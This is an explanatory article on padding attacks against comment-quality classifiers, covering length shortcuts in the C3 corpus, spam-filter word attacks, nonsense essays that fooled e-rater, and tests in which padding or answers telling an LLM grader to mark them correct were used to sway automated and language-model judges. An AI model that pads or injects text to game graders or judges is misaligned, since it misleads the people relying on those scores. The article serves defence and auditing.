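# Padding attacks on comment-quality classifiers: how long, low-quality text exploits models that reward length, and how to defend against it

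## What comment-quality classifiers do and why they come to reward length

A comment-quality classifier is a model that scores or labels a comment by how much it adds to the discussion. News sites and forums can use the score to decide which comments readers see first. In most collections of comments, the good ones are longer than the bad ones, and a model trained on one can pick up a length shortcut, a learned rule that treats longer text as better regardless of its content. Someone who knows or guesses this can carry out a padding attack, which means padding a poor comment with words that carry no information or argument so that the model scores it as good.

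### Removing bad comments and promoting good ones

In most automated moderation, a model scores comments for insults, threats or hate speech, and the site deletes or hides those that score badly and leaves the rest in order of time or votes. Sites can also promote good comments. The New York Times has employed full-time moderators since 2007 to review every comment, and they tag exemplary ones as "NYT Picks". Many publishers that could not moderate on that scale closed their comment sections instead. In *Classifying Constructive Comments*, Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues (2020) set out to automate part of the promotion, on the theory that displaying good comments prominently encourages more of them.

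Low toxicity is not enough to identify a good comment. "Another wonderful read! Thanks Maggie!" is polite but adds nothing, while a commenter can call two politicians names and still make an argument worth reading. Kolhatkar and colleagues found that toxicity and constructiveness were largely separate, though the comments they studied had already passed moderation and were rarely very toxic. Votes are also an unreliable measure of quality. Constructiveness often diverges from likes and replies, according to research reviewed in *HotComment* (2026), and an earlier study of the New York Times found that readers' favourites and editors' picks overlapped by only 17.2%.

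Böwing and Gildersleve (2024) cite that last figure in *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums*, where they also collect evidence on how little of a discussion people read. On some platforms users view 3% of the comments, and most users never change the default sorting. In their own dataset of 1.2 million comments from the Austrian newspaper Der Standard, discussions in which editors had pinned a comment averaged 537 comments.

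So the two jobs tolerate different mistakes. Take a discussion of 500 comments, a page that shows ten of them, and a model that misjudges ten of the 500. If the model is a removal filter and the ten are insults that slipped through, they lie scattered among 490 other comments and most readers never meet them. If the model ranks for quality and the ten are poor comments with very high scores, they fill the page. A false positive, meaning a poor comment that the model labels constructive, can therefore do far more damage than its share of the error rate suggests. A false negative, a constructive comment that the model labels poor, is unfair to its author but costs readers less, because the next good comment moves up into the free place. (This assumes a good supply. The median discussion at Der Standard had 79 comments, and a thread of that size may not contain ten good ones.)

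### What counts as constructive

Kolhatkar and colleagues define constructive comments as high-quality comments that contribute to the conversation. In their fuller description, based partly on a survey of online users, a constructive comment is relevant to the article, aims at civil dialogue and not merely at provoking an emotional response, and addresses specific points, backing them with appropriate evidence. It is typically an opinion supported by reasons, evidence or experience.

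The group built the Constructive Comments Corpus, or C3, to train models. It holds 12,000 top-level comments on opinion articles that The Globe and Mail, a Canadian national newspaper, published between 2012 and 2016. Three to five crowd workers, paid 8 cents per judgement, judged each comment after reading the article. Each worker recorded whether they agreed with the comment, ticked any constructive and non-constructive characteristics they saw, and gave an overall verdict. The researchers combined the verdicts into a score between 0 and 1 and split the corpus at 0.5, which left 6,516 constructive comments and 5,484 non-constructive ones.

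| Characteristic | Comments that have it | Weight in predicting the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages dialogue, contributes something substantial | 7,704 | 0.77 |
| Provides a solution | 5,741 | 0.74 |
| Targets specific points | 6,897 | 0.59 |
| Provides evidence | 5,551 | 0.58 |
| Tells a personal story or experience | 4,217 | 0.53 |
| Provocative | 5,557 | −0.38 |
| Does not respect the views of others | 3,043 | −0.39 |
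| Sarcastic | 4,685 | −0.42 |
| Not relevant to the article | 3,833 | −0.84 |
| Unsubstantial | 7,532 | −1.17 |

The weights come from a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that predicts the verdict from the boxes workers ticked. A positive weight makes a "constructive" verdict more likely, and a negative weight makes it less likely. Being unsubstantial has the largest weight, about three times that of being provocative, disrespectful or sarcastic. It is also the fault that a hurried worker could most easily judge from a comment's length.

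Krippendorff's alpha measures how much annotators agree on such labels beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. C3 averaged 0.71, compared with 0.49 for an earlier, smaller corpus by two members of the same group. Workers were unanimous on about two thirds of the comments, and roughly a tenth ended without a clear consensus. There was some sign that workers favoured opinions they shared. But when one worker agreed with a comment and another disagreed with it, the two still gave the same verdict 81.2% of the time, so the label mostly measures something other than whether workers share the commenter's opinion.

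A professional moderator also reviewed 100 comments and agreed with the crowd on 87% of them. In most of the other cases, the crowd was more lenient. For example, the crowd passed the comment "Any kind of segregation is abhorrent and cannot be accepted," but she did not. In her note, she first described it as "Short", then complained that it offers no solution and leaves no room for other views.

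### Length and quality in real data

A 2015 analysis that Kolhatkar and colleagues report found that New York Times Picks, which editors choose, averaged 127.2 words, over 50% more than the 81.7 for other comments. In C3, the correlation between a comment's word count and its constructiveness label is 0.65. Correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect rising one. If half of all comments were long and half short, and half were constructive, a correlation of 0.65 would mean that the rule "long means constructive" was right about 82 times in 100. Real lengths do not fall into two groups, but length is evidently a good predictor of the label.

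The researchers noticed the same preference for length in themselves. Their paper illustrates the range of quality with five real comments, which they picked before they had thought about length. The best, in which the writer recalls a strategist telling a candidate to promise national daycare without meaning it, has about 125 words, while the thank-you to Maggie has five.

Much of this correlation with length is justified. Giving reasons takes words, and so does every positive entry in the table above, such as proposing a solution or telling a story from experience. People who intend to contribute something tend to write more. Human labels also correlate with length, so a classifier whose scores did not would probably be a bad one. What counts as long varies from site to site. The average comment at Der Standard is 27.6 words, about a third of the length of a typical unpicked comment in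 the New York Times figures.

The trouble begins when the model credits the length itself and not the reasons that usually come with it.

### How a correlation becomes a shortcut

A classifier learns from a training set, a collection of comments with their labels. Training adjusts the model's internal weights so that its outputs come closer to the labels, and it keeps whatever reduces the error, for whatever reason it does so. The simplest kind of model shows what follows:

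log-odds of "constructive" = a × length + b × reasons + c

Here the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "constructive" divided by the probability of "not constructive", and a, b and c are weights set by training. If quality depended only on reasons, and the model could measure them perfectly, a, the weight on length, would be zero. But no model can measure reasons perfectly. It has to infer them from words such as "because" or "therefore", which are sometimes missing from good arguments and sometimes present in bad ones, whereas it can count words without error. Since long comments usually do contain reasons, length helps predict quality when those other signs are unreliable, so a comes out positive.

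Giving weight to length makes the model more accurate on ordinary comments, but padding adds words without adding reasons. If the length weight a were 0.03 per word (an invented figure), sixty empty words would add 1.8 to the log-odds and raise the predicted probability that a comment is constructive from 25% to 67%.

A classifier can reward length even when word count is not one of its features. Counts of phrases, named people and places, and punctuation marks tend to rise with the length of a text. One common readability score also depends on length, and Kolhatkar and colleagues point out that many of their best-performing features were related to length in some way, which earlier work had not examined. A neural network builds its own features from the text, so it can learn a proxy for length that nobody designed.

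The standard evaluation does not expose the problem either. Builders hold back part of the data as a test set that is not used in training; for C3 the split was 80% for training and 20% for testing. They usually report F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the comments labelled constructive that really are constructive, and recall is the share of the constructive comments that the model labelled as such. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so it reaches 1 only if both do. An F1 score means little without a baseline, because on a corpus with C3's proportions, a program that called every comment constructive would have a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of about 0.70.

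A model using only four simple measures of length scored 0.93 on the C3 test set, level with the best neural networks in the paper. The test comments came from the same newspaper as the training comments and had the same link between length and quality, so a model that relied on length could do well on both. The test set also probably contains few deliberately long and empty comments, because people commenting at the Globe and Mail in those years had no quality ranking to exploit. Kolhatkar and colleagues conclude that length would not make a useful classifier despite its high score, because it is "trivially gamed".

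### Where sites get their scores now

Saltz, Jalan and Acosta (2024), in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect*, studied what happens when a quality score decides the order of comments. They tested three classifiers built at Jigsaw, a Google unit that makes tools for online conversation. They showed 460 American news readers mock-ups of the comment sections under two New York Times articles, a political opinion piece and a list of restaurants. For each article, a reader saw either ten comments in the order the newspaper's site had displayed them or the ten that scored highest for constructiveness, curiosity or personal stories. The political piece had 1,317 comments, so each ranking selected fewer than one in a hundred.

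Under the political piece, readers found the constructive selection of comments more informative (2.69 against 2.13 on a four-point scale), trustworthy and interesting than the newspaper's own order, and they thought hostile replies were less likely. The selection for curiosity significantly raised their confidence that others would treat them with respect, but the constructive selection did not. Under the restaurant list, the constructive selection improved only informativeness.

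The constructive selection also typically had the longest comments, and many readers disliked this. One found it "a little exhausting to read it all". Ten comments under each of two articles are too few to show whether the classifier favoured length or the most constructive comments were simply the long ones. Saltz and colleagues still say a ranking should take verbosity into account.

Jigsaw has offered scores of this kind through its Perspective API, which rates comments that a site's software sends to it. Perspective began with toxicity and later added experimental "bridging" attributes such as reasoning, curiosity and compassion. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used these attributes in live feeds in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. For six months around the 2024 American election, a browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X, and two of the five experimental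 rankings relied on Perspective. The one that only promoted bridging content reduced partisan animosity by about 0.02 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, according to the summary in Prosocial Design Network's *Upranking Civility*. The one that also demoted toxic content produced a significant reduction. The case for promoting good comments therefore rests more on how readers rate a comment section than on any proven change in their attitudes.

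Perspective's last day of service will be 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not directly help sites move to another tool. It is closing the service, it says, because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, have been recommending general language models for toxicity detection to users of its Perspective plugin. The same models can also rate quality. *Can AI Gauge Deliberative Quality?* (Puschmann, 2026) used one to score 64,223 German-language comments about climate change for rationality, civility and other qualities. Yahoo! JAPAN News ranks comments with its own constructiveness model. A site without the means to build such a model can still train a small classifier on a public corpus such as C3, though the classifier will inherit the corpus's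 length correlation, or it can prompt a general model and test what that model rewards.

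## Describing the attack: what a bad actor wants, knows and can change

Whether padding threatens a particular site depends on who would do it and what they would gain. Security engineers record this in a threat model, a description of the attacker that a defender can test against. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) base their model on the attacker's goal, knowledge of the classifier, and capability, meaning which data the attacker can alter and by how much. They advise simulating the likely attacks before a classifier goes into use. Ordinary testing assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones, but attackers have good reason to make theirs different.

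Kolhatkar and colleagues warned of padding attacks in *Classifying Constructive Comments* but did not carry one out. Their tests used comments as people had originally written them. Much of the published evidence on the effects of added text comes from studies of older targets, mainly spam filters and automated essay graders.

### What the attacker wants

The easiest goal is to pass a fixed threshold, such as a score below which a site might hide comments or hold them for a moderator. Reaching the top of the page is harder because the comment has to outscore the others, so the score it needs depends on how good or how long they are. Some attackers may mainly want to bury other people's comments. If the first page shows ten comments, ten padded ones can fill it and push the rest of the discussion onto pages that few readers open. In security terms, getting a bad input accepted violates the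 system's integrity, while crowding out honest users violates its availability.

An invented classifier shows how much text each goal might take. Suppose that word count is its only feature, with these made-up weights:

log-odds of "constructive" = −3 + 0.05 × number of words

A 20-word comment gets log-odds of −2, or a probability of 12%. Adding 80 words of padding raises its log-odds to 2, or 88%. If the site's threshold is 50%, the attacker can stop at 60 words in total. If the page shows ten comments and the tenth-best in the thread scores 98%, the attacker needs 138 words to get onto it. To take over the whole page, the attacker needs ten comments that each outscore the best existing one. If that one scores 99.5%, each must be 166 words long.

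A real classifier has other features, some of which would count against the comment, so padding would usually help less than this. But the order of difficulty should stay the same, and it should still be easier to succeed in a quiet thread, where competing comments are fewer and probably weaker.

### What the attacker knows

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) use the standard distinction between white-box and black-box attacks. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no inside knowledge and works from the model's outputs. They consider black-box attacks more realistic.

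A commenter on a news site may know even less at first, because a site can publish the order of comments without their scores. But anyone can see whether long comments rank near the top, or post a comment and see where it ranks. Honest commenters can also notice that length helps and start writing longer comments, without meaning any harm. An attacker can learn far more about a classifier trained on C3, because the data and code are public. Kolhatkar and colleagues also released an interactive demo that classified comments. An attacker could train a near copy of the site's classifier and practise on it.

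Research on spam filters suggests how much an attacker gains from each level of knowledge. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek (2005) trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled. The filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, set word weights differently, but both add up the weights of the words in a message and block it if the total is too high. A "good word" lowers the total because it appears mostly in legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

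| Words the spammer adds | Test messages needed | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictionary words | None | Backfires | Backfires |
| Common English words, best list | None | 898 | 845 |
| Words much commoner in ordinary English than in spam, best list | None | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found by testing | 3,083 to 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Strongest good words found by testing | 61,982 to 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

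To find words by testing, the attacker starts with a message that the filter barely blocks, adds one dictionary word at a time and notes which words get it past the filter. The figures in the table are estimates from average word weights. Those for spammers who sent no test messages also depend on a lucky choice of word list, since the best list for one filter was the worst for the other. Lowd and Meek also tried the attack directly, with up to 100 words added to each message from lists found by testing. The amount of spam blocked fell by at least 63% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy.

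Biggio and colleagues gave their simulated spammer complete knowledge of the filter. The spammer could add good words or disguise bad ones, and 30 to 50 such changes per message were enough to get all the test spam past all eight filters. The filters had performed about equally well on unmodified mail, and their designer could not have detected this weakness from those results.

Random words backfired because spammers were already stuffing their messages with them, so the filters had learned to associate them with spam. The attacker had to find the right words, and attackers who knew more needed a few dozen or fewer instead of over a hundred. A length shortcut is easier to exploit because almost any word will do. Someone who has never seen the model can guess that adding text helps, and knowing more mostly helps them decide when to stop.

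Newer filters are vulnerable too. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, fine-tuned two neural language models, BERT and GPT-2, as spam filters on two collections of email. They then added 11 or 23 words they had chosen by studying a simpler filter. Every spam message got through when the words were at the very start, though this result probably has a mundane explanation. When the words were at the end, 1% to 12% got through, compared with 0% to 11% without an attack.

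Tang and Li attribute the difference to the way such models use early context. However, their filters processed only the first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each message. Words added at the start would have pushed much of the spam past that limit, while words added at the end often fell beyond it. Any comment classifier that cuts off its input has the same weakness, because a polite preamble could push the text that follows past the limit. So a builder should know the limit and how many comments exceed it.

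### What the attacker can change

In a padding attack, the attacker can change only their own text, not the article, the other comments or the model. The classifiers that Kolhatkar and colleagues built judge a comment by its text alone, so the attacker controls the whole input. They suggest that a site could combine the text score with a user's history, which would be harder to fake quickly.

An attacker can also influence the model itself if the site retrains it on recent comments. If the site treats comments that ranked well as good examples, successful padding would enter the training data and strengthen the model's tendency to reward length.

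The attacker is also limited because the padded comment usually still has to serve its purpose. A spam email has to sell something even after the spammer adds good words, and readers have to notice an insult or a slogan despite the padding. Tang and Li point out that odd words at the top of an email put off human readers, but that is also where the words work best for the spammer. An attacker who only wants to bury other people's comments can ignore this limit, since nobody needs to read the padding.

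Padding can come from several sources. The table lists the main kinds and the features each could change in a model like the feature-based ones trained on C3. The entries follow from how those features are defined, and the size of each effect will vary by model.

| Kind of padding | Features it can move | Simple sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the comment's own sentences | Numbers of words, sentences and punctuation marks | Word sequences that recur within the comment |
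| Restating the article | The same counts, names of people and places, overlap with the article's wording | Long stretches shared with the article |
| Generic filler ("this is an important issue for all of us") | The same counts, abstract nouns such as "issue" and "problem" | Text that would fit under any article |
| Connectives without an argument | "Therefore", "due to", "undoubtedly" and similar words | The same few connectives, often in the same order |
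| Pasted text | Any of these, depending on the source | A match with an earlier comment or a web page |
| Machine-written elaboration | Length, connectives, readability score | None as simple as the others |

Repetition is the crudest form of padding. It raises totals but leaves averages such as words per sentence unchanged, so it would barely affect the output of a model that relied on averages. Restating the article is harder to deal with because some rankers treat word overlap between comment and article as a sign of relevance. A summary of the article has high overlap but adds nothing for people who have just read the article.

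Adding connectives probably helps an attacker less than adding length. On the C3 test set, a model using only argumentation features, such as connectives and reasoning verbs, had an F1 of 0.76, while a model using only the four length features had an F1 of 0.93.

### Nonsense essays and the detectors built in reply

People tried most of these tricks on automated essay graders years ago. The best-documented grader is e-rater, which Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses to help score exams such as the Graduate Record Examination. It measures features of an essay, such as its organisation and the rarity of its vocabulary, and uses a weighted sum of them to predict the score a human would give.

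Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, review earlier attempts to fool such systems. In a 2001 study, experts asked to trick e-rater succeeded by repeating the same paragraphs many times. A 2014 study altered answers to three short-answer graders by changing their length, reusing words from the question or adding general academic words, and found that some of these simple strategies had large effects. The graders varied greatly in how susceptible they were, and the researchers could not predict this from the design alone. Fancier vocabulary had less effect, as 80% to 90% of e-rater's scores stayed the same when another group replaced up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms.

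Les Perelman, a writing researcher at MIT, ran the most extreme test. In 2014, he and three undergraduates built the BABEL generator, which takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking gibberish full of rare words. One essay begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020), he describes submitting 38 of these essays to ETS's paid practice site. None scored below 4 on the six-point scale, and 16 received a 6.

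Fourteen of those 16 essays had between 950 and 999 words. E-rater accepted up to 1,000, so Perelman had made longer essays by generating two on the same keywords and shuffling their paragraphs together, which is close to pure padding. The essays were also full of rare words, which e-rater rewards, so length doesn't fully explain their scores.

ETS already had automatic flags for repetition, restated prompts and excessive length. Cahill and colleagues generated 106,239 BABEL essays and ran them through e-rater. None of the flags caught the essays, and most scored 4 or 5. A newer version of e-rater gave many of them lower scores, but these were still much too high. The researchers then trained a separate classifier to tell BABEL essays from real ones, using features that e-rater already computes. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. On 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer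 than a hundred, nearly all of which were unscorable or had a human score of 0 or 1.

Detecting this generator was easy because its vocabulary is so strange. For a more general method, Cahill and colleagues averaged how closely each pair of words in an essay is related in meaning. On four of five exam tasks, even the most cohesive BABEL essays only matched the least cohesive human ones. On the fifth, where students summarised two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably. The measure would probably catch few padded comments that stay on topic, because a comment that restates an article uses closely related words.

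Perelman argues that the detector solves a problem that does not exist, because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. He says students can instead learn to inflate their essays and memorise long words, and he thinks e-rater will almost certainly miss that. He gives an old example of coaching at Brooklyn College, where readers found a batch of placement essays that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Cahill and colleagues concede that nonsense mixed with reasonable text would be harder to detect, but they doubt that it would fool a grader as well.

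His argument applies differently to comments. Commenters can use any software at home, so text generators are a practical threat to a comment section even if they never were to an exam. His point about coaching applies equally to comments. Training a detector on one kind of padding gives little assurance that it will catch the next kind.

Graders built on large language models resist some of the crudest attacks. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested such a grader on 1,000 examples each of empty answers ("I don't know"), answers that told it to mark them correct, and answers that imitated its scoring format. The grader rejected over 90% of each group. It sometimes failed when given only the word "solution", reconstructing a correct justification from the reference answer. These attacks contain either no content or an obvious trick, so they are a poor guide to padding.

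*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to rate or compare texts, by padding one of the candidate answers with redundant but fluent words. With ordinary prompting, the judges' verdicts shifted moderately toward the padded answer, by 0.04 to 0.11 on a measure of how much of the outcome moved. One alternative prompting method reduced the shift to nearly zero, while another made the judges more susceptible to padding.

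### What padding costs

Lowd and Meek weigh the effort of testing against the size of the audience. Sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable if the resulting word list gets 10 million messages through, while even 10,000 may be too many for a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. A comment reaches only the readers of one discussion, so few commenters could justify thousands of tests, but padding hardly needs any. Most of the effort used to go into writing the filler. At 40 words a minute, 80 words of filler take two minutes, which is trivial for one comment but adds up to more than three hours for a hundred.

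Copying is quicker, and it is common among long comments. Li, Gharibshah and colleagues (2018), in *TrollSpot*, collected almost 7 million comments that 201,112 users had posted through Disqus, a company that runs comment sections for other websites. The comments came from CNBC, ABC News, Bloomberg Views and a Disqus news channel between November 2015 and July 2016. Of these, 91% were under 100 words. Only 14,838, about 0.2%, had more than 500 words, and 47% of those were verbatim copies of another comment by the same user. The share of copies rose to 63% above 1,000 words and to 83% at 2,000 or more.

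Li and colleagues read this as a sign of spam, and nothing in their data suggests that the users were trying to please a quality model. The finding is still useful to a defender. Longer comments are usually better in C3, but a model that extends this rule to 1,000 words will promote a group of comments that were mostly copies on these sites.

It also makes duplicate detection an easy first defence. A site can strip out capitals, punctuation and extra spaces, store a short fingerprint of each comment, and check new comments against the stored fingerprints before the classifier scores them. Comparing overlapping runs of about eight words would also catch partial copies, repetition within a comment and text lifted from the article. Some matches will be innocent, such as a reader reposting an answer in a second thread, so a match is a better reason to withhold promotion than to delete. The Disqus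 figures cover comments of over 500 words, while the invented classifier above needed only 60 to 166, and copying may be much rarer at that length.

Before language models, an attacker could produce padding with little effort or make it original, but not both. Lowd and Meek predicted in 2005 that this would change. They wrote that a filter might look for lists of unrelated words, but spammers could hide the words in paragraphs found online or have a language model turn them into sentences. Today's models can write fluent filler on the topic of any article and word it differently each time.

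Using a language model can change features that the C3 models measure, even when the commenter means well. In *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues (2025) asked people in India and the United States to reply to hostile Reddit threads about Islam and homosexuality. Some wrote unaided, and others wrote a draft and had GPT-4 make it more constructive. Where people used its suggestions, the average comment grew from 49 words to 73. It also gained connectives and reasoning verbs, even after the researchers adjusted for the extra length. Its score on the SMOG index, which estimates the years of schooling needed to understand a text, rose from 5.9 to 14.8. The C3 models' features include length, connectives and the SMOG index.

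Some of these additions may have improved the argument rather than padded it. Readers who compared comments written entirely by GPT-4 with comments people wrote unaided found the GPT-4 comments more constructive in 74% of pairs. This adds to the defender's difficulty, because the same request can produce either a better argument or a longer comment that still has no argument, and the surface features change in the same way in both cases.

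The people with GPT-4 took 5.2 minutes on average, compared with 6.7 for those without it. They saved only a modest amount of time because they had to write a draft first and many cared what the final comment said. Someone who wants only bulk can skip the draft and ask for a hundred versions at once.

Duplicate detection would probably miss most of the resulting comments. Comments that different people wrote with GPT-4, on the same thread and from the same side, were no more alike in wording than comments written without it. But each of those started from a different person's draft, and a hundred versions of one attacker's comment might resemble each other more. A site can make that attack harder by limiting how many comments a new account may post, which barely affects honest newcomers.

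## Checking whether the human labels reward padding

A classifier learns what counts as a good comment from the people who labelled its training data. Suppose those people would label a 20-word comment with no substance as poor, but label it constructive once someone added 80 words of filler. A model that matched their judgments perfectly would promote the padded version. It would also get a perfect test score, because the same people labelled the test set. Comparing the model's output with the labels can't reveal this fault, so a builder should check the labels before examining the model.

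### Three reasons why longer comments get better labels

The correlation of 0.65 between length and label in C3 could have arisen in several ways.

Longer comments may score higher because they say more. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives an example from a related task, in which six LLM judges scored answers against lists of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74. But the answers came from two families of language models, and both families averaged about 0.87 even though one wrote more than twice as much as the other (about 520 characters against 230). Longer answers scored higher when they covered more of the criteria, and a wordy style alone did not raise scores. If people label comments this way, the labels are sound, and any reliance on length as a shortcut is the classifier's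 error.

Length may also sway the raters. Someone who judges hundreds of comments for a few cents each could take a long paragraph as a sign of effort without checking whether it makes an argument. The labels would then be wrong on the padded comments that an attacker would write.

The fault may instead lie in how the builder collected the sample. One training set in *Classifying Constructive Comments* used 15,147 New York Times Picks as its good examples and 15,178 comments from unconstructive Yahoo News threads as its bad ones. If people write longer comments at the Times than at Yahoo, length will predict the label in this set even if no rater cared about length. C3 avoids this problem because all its comments come from one newspaper and workers judged each one separately.

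Uneven sampling is the easiest of these causes to check. The builder computes the correlation between length and label within each source, and if it mostly disappears there, the mixing of sources produced it. (In the Times and Yahoo set even this is impossible, because each source has only one label.)

Existing labels seldom show whether longer comments are better or raters only think so. In *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) tried to separate the two using 2,389 English essays by German and Swiss students, scored by trained raters at ETS. The students' English proficiency and background explained 38% of the variation in scores, and adding word count raised this to 62%. The increase could reflect rater bias or writing skills that the proficiency measures missed. Finding out which requires changing a text's length without changing its content,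 then checking whether its score changes.

### The NeurIPS trial

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether padding makes a review look better. They ran the trial at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference where researchers review each other's submitted papers.

The team chose ten papers, picked one review of each at random and wrote a longer version by hand. They opened sections with sentences that only repeated the heading, copied the summary into other sections, wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as prose and pasted in the paper's abstract. In one review the heading "Cons:" became "Let me now discuss what I perceive are the cons of the paper". The mean length rose from 268 words to 755.

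The evaluators were 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference or overseen their reviewing. Each received one of the ten papers with either the original review or the padded one, chosen at random, and nobody told them the trial was about length. They rated the review's overall quality from 1 to 7 and their agreement with four statements about it on a five-point scale.

Goldberg and colleagues measured the effect of padding by comparing every score for a padded review with every score for the original of the same review. A pair counts 1 if the padded version scored higher, 0.5 if the two tied and 0 if it scored lower. The average over all pairs is the chance that a padded review scores higher than its original, with ties split evenly, and 0.5 means that padding has no effect. For example, if three people give the original 3, 4 and 4, and three others give the padded version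 3, 4 and 5, the nine pairs add up to 5.5 and the average is 0.61.

| What evaluators rated | Chance that the padded version wins | Rise in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (7-point scale) | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Covers all required aspects (5-point) | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Gives constructive feedback (5-point) | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Supports its evaluations well (5-point) | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Shows understanding of the paper (5-point) | 0.57 | 0.25 |

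The 95% confidence interval for the overall effect runs from 0.60 to 0.69. Goldberg and colleagues also shuffled the padded and original conditions among the evaluators 20,000 times, and almost none of the shuffles produced an effect as large as the observed one. The four narrower effects remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

An effect of 0.64 can change many labels. If scores follow a bell curve, it is a shift of about half a standard deviation. On a yes-or-no question, that shift would raise the share of raters who approve of a poor comment from 30% to about 49%. If five raters decide by majority vote, the comment's chance of a "constructive" label would rise from 16% to about 49%.

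The result for coverage probably overstates the bias. The form told evaluators that a complete review comments on a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, and writing out the multiple-choice answers added those words to the text. Evaluators who gave credit for this were lenient, but they had some grounds for it. The other effects are harder to excuse this way.

It is unclear how far the result applies to news comments. The padding added nearly 500 words, while 91% of the Disqus comments described earlier had under 100. People expect peer reviews to be thorough but may not expect that of comments. The trial also defined "constructive" more narrowly, mainly as suggesting improvements and being polite. The evaluators were volunteers who knew they were in an experiment and that their scores had no consequences. Crowd workers may be more hurried and so easier to impress, or they may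 resent reading filler. The trial makes rater bias a serious possibility for comments, but a builder shouldn't use its figures to estimate the size of that bias.

### Other tests of raters and length

Later experiments point in both directions, and the way they present the texts seems to matter.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, asked GPT-4o to lengthen answers to everyday questions without changing anything else. For each of 100 pairs, three crowd workers compared the longer and shorter versions side by side. A majority of the three preferred the longer answer only 33.7% of the time. This is the opposite of the NeurIPS result, but these workers could see that both answers made the same points and had to justify their choice in writing, whereas each NeurIPS evaluator saw only one version.

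Seeing two texts together may not help if their content differs. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to choose between pieces of legal work that a language model had written to different standards. In one set of 300 comparisons, 12 lawyers chose the better piece 70.3% of the time. When the model rewrote the weaker piece to be longer than the better one, the same lawyers chose the better piece only 43.7% of the time. Yang and colleagues caution that the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, so this isn't a clean test of padding.

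In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people read a language model's explanations of its answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Each person saw only one version of any explanation. Longer explanations raised their confidence in the answers but made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compared answers in several languages, also found that human raters slightly preferred longer answers, but the comparison did not hold content constant.

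Some raters mark long texts down. In a second experiment, Fleckenstein and colleagues gave 84 trainee teachers essays of three lengths, with the same mix of professional scores at each length. Among the weak essays, the trainees gave short ones an average of 2.33 and long ones 1.49. The trainees may have lost patience with long, bad writing. Or the professionals may have scored the long essays too generously, in which case the trainees were right to score them lower.

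Labelling projects such as C3 show workers one comment at a time, as the NeurIPS trial did with reviews, so workers can't compare the comment with a shorter one that makes the same points.

### What the C3 expert check adds

The nearest thing to a check on C3's labels is the professional moderator's review of 100 comments, described earlier. She agreed with the crowd on 87% of them, and with a random sample of that size, the agreement across the whole corpus could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. When the crowd erred, it was mostly too lenient, which is the kind of error a padding attack needs.

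One of the 13 disagreements shows how a rater can mistake engagement for substance. In 72 words, the commenter asks who issues press credentials, says that someone needs to find an answer for all governments, and urges everyone to get on board. The moderator could see why the crowd had passed the comment, since its questions relate to the article, but she concluded that the commenter had either not read or not understood the article. The crowd also passed the ten-word comment about segregation, so length can't fully explain the crowd's leniency.

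Thirteen disagreements are too few to show whether the crowd was more lenient towards long comments. Like the C3 test set, the sample probably contains little deliberate padding, and the moderator's complaint that the segregation comment was short suggests that she may have preferred longer comments herself. High agreement among the workers doesn't rule out a shared bias towards length, because people with the same bias will agree with each other.

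### A small labelling audit

A builder can run a version of the NeurIPS trial on comments in a few days, using the same kind of raters who produced the labels.

1. Choose about 100 comments from the site. Most should be ones that raters have already found poor, because those are what an attacker would pad.
2. Write a padded version of each. Use several kinds of padding, such as repetition, a summary of the article and generic filler, and stay within the lengths that real commenters write. If a language model does the padding, it may also improve the style. Bharadwaj and colleagues dealt with this by having the model shorten its own longer version and using the result as the short text, so that both versions were the model's work.
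3. Ask a second person to look for any reason, fact or example that appears only in the padded version, and rewrite the padding if there is one.
4. Assign the versions at random. Each rater should see only one version of any comment, and about half of each rater's test comments should be padded. Mix them with ordinary comments, keep the original instructions, form and pay, and don't mention length.
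5. For each comment, subtract the share of "constructive" verdicts on the short version from the share on the padded one, then average the differences. Apply the usual threshold too, and count how many final labels change.

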